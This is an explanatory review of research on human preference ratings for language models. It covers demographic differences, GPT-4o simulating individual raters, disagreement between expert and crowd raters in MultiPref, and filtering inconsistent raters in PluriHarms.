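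Group differences can matter for a decision even when they predict individuals' choices poorly. Kirk and colleagues simulated having 100 participants choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative sample, but it suited non-white participants less well. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four.

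The survey by Zhang and colleagues makes countries easier to compare because participants everywhere judged the same prompts in translation, with about 5,000 people per prompt. The Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 raters, has less overlap in the prompts people judged. The survey found that values varied widely within each country, so knowing a person's country leaves much uncertain about that person's values.

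Group membership can also predict choices poorly because the available responses express similar values. If both replies to a grieving user are secular, religious and secular raters have little reason to choose differently. Zhang and colleagues collected four responses at a time from each of 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put security above self-expression.

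The researchers then relabelled PRISM's responses with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on these labels barely moved a model towards that value, with win rates over the original model close to 50%. When the researchers generated more varied responses, win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. Weak group differences in PRISM are therefore poor evidence that the groups share the same values, because even labels from a judge with a single fixed value had little effect on the model.

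### Simulating a person from a profile

In 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, returned for a second study. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each participant talk with four models and rank them in four separate trials. Participants again wrote their own prompts, so there was little overlap between different people's prompts. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

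The simulated participants came close to the overall popularity of the four models, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. (A high correlation is easier to reach with only four models.) They were much worse at finding a person's favourite:

| Method | Matched the person's top choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
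| The person's own ratings from the same trial | 68.8% |

The last row compares each person's ratings of the models with their own ranking of them, so it measures agreement between two kinds of answer rather than stability over time. Participants chose the most popular model in 31.8% of trials after seeing one response from each. Always guessing that model would therefore probably do about as well as the weaker simulation, with no information about the participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better.

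A description of a group can also make its members look too similar. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about abortion laws. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a five-point scale, and the two groups had the same average. The men all chose the second or third point, while two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle point and one chose "very offensive". When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%.

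Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models on three datasets with 971 raters and about six ratings per text. They found that adding demographic profiles moved the models' answers closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A developer who used such profiles to represent missing minority raters could obscure those raters' views.

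### Crowd workers and experts on the same items

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how much the choice of raters matters for individual items. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair.

The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so any "expert majority" depends heavily on the rule for resolving splits. Jha's rule gave priority to A, then B, then a tie. Under this rule, experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order. The table shows the results under other rules.

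| Rule for a split between two raters | Pairs with opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie (Jha's rule) | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave out pairs with a split | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Jha's rule produces many reversals because it can turn a disagreement among experts into one between experts and crowd workers. If the experts split between A and B while both crowd workers choose B, the rule counts the experts as favouring A. The last row avoids this by including only the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other.

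Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged the same items. On 246 items with no split in either group, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, and the ranking of six models again stayed the same.

Two groups of raters can produce the same ranking of models while disagreeing on many individual comparisons, because their disagreements can cancel out. In a constructed example, experts and crowd workers compare two models on 1,000 pairs of responses, and each group prefers the first model in 550. The groups could agree on every pair. They could also disagree on 900, if only the experts prefer the first model in 450 pairs, only the crowd workers prefer it in another 450, and both groups prefer it in the remaining 100.

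The reversals do not prove that experts and crowd workers differ as groups. Suppose all four raters come from one population and, for each pair of responses, 80% of that population prefers the same one. When the first two raters agree with each other and the last two do too, the two groups of raters would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time, which is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref. A better test would swap one expert with one crowd worker for each pair of responses and check whether reversals become less common.

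The stable ranking of six models is also partly luck. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

Jha estimated what would happen if ten hypothetical models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. Neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each pair of neighbours would have about a 20% chance of swapping places. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap would be 86%. The estimate assumes that the models' win rates shift independently and follow a normal distribution, and six models are too few to check this well.

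Differences that cancel out in a ranking still matter to anyone who uses the individual labels. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs and found that they agreed with the crowd workers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Developers who report that an automated judge agrees with humans should therefore specify which group of raters they compared it with. Jha suspects that reward models are also affected but did not train any to test this.

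### Filtering out inconsistent raters

If raters often contradict themselves, removing the least consistent ones might leave a clearer record of what people value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues, reports what this does to the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

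$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near one means a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other raters.

The researchers' main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or just under 19%, so the 18.6% figure may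 include both.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it does not compare answers to the same question. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests with different levels of harm. For example, a careful rater might give five privacy requests scores of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 according to how dangerous each is. If the rater's scores on other themes are just as spread out, the ratio is about one and the rater looks inconsistent. A rater who gives all five requests 80 because they concern privacy would have a ratio of zero.

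Filtering could remove people who judge case by case and sincerely find fewer requests harmful. The 13-point difference fits this explanation as well as it fits the researchers' view that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. Demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so filtering is less likely to remove mainly one demographic group. It could still remove a minority opinion held by people of every background. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information, and they leave open whether it improves reward models.

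Asking a rater the same question more than once gives better evidence of inconsistency. In PRISM, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. A rater with a sincere but unusual view would normally pass such a test, because it compares the rater's answers with each other rather than with other people's, but could still fail if the two wordings seemed importantly different.

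### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently rather than because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. More precise instructions would remove this kind of disagreement, but not a dispute about religion.

Raters may also have no settled view, and build one from whatever they notice first. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while "ignoring alarms" at 100 for harm, but scored a request for a plan that involved "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" at zero. Others may not have read the response. Someone in PRISM gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's question, and later gave the same reply 1. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist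 among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

Disagreement among raters also depends on the prompt's content. Li and colleagues found more disagreement about prompts with medium to high levels of harm than about clearly harmless ones. For example, ratings varied widely for a question about which objects academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A researcher or someone at risk could ask this question.

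Jha found little sign in MultiPref that raters disagree mainly when two responses are almost equally good. Experts and crowd workers gave different majority labels to about 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. But a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any one response, so closely matched responses could still explain part of the disagreement.

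Style clearly affects choices. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a participant chose it by 1.57. In the original PRISM data, longer responses also scored higher, while phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered the score and outright refusals lowered it further. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in those scores. Such preferences change the pooled share even when every rater holds them equally strongly, but they cause disagreement only when they vary between raters, for instance when one rater sees a refusal as responsible and another finds it patronising.
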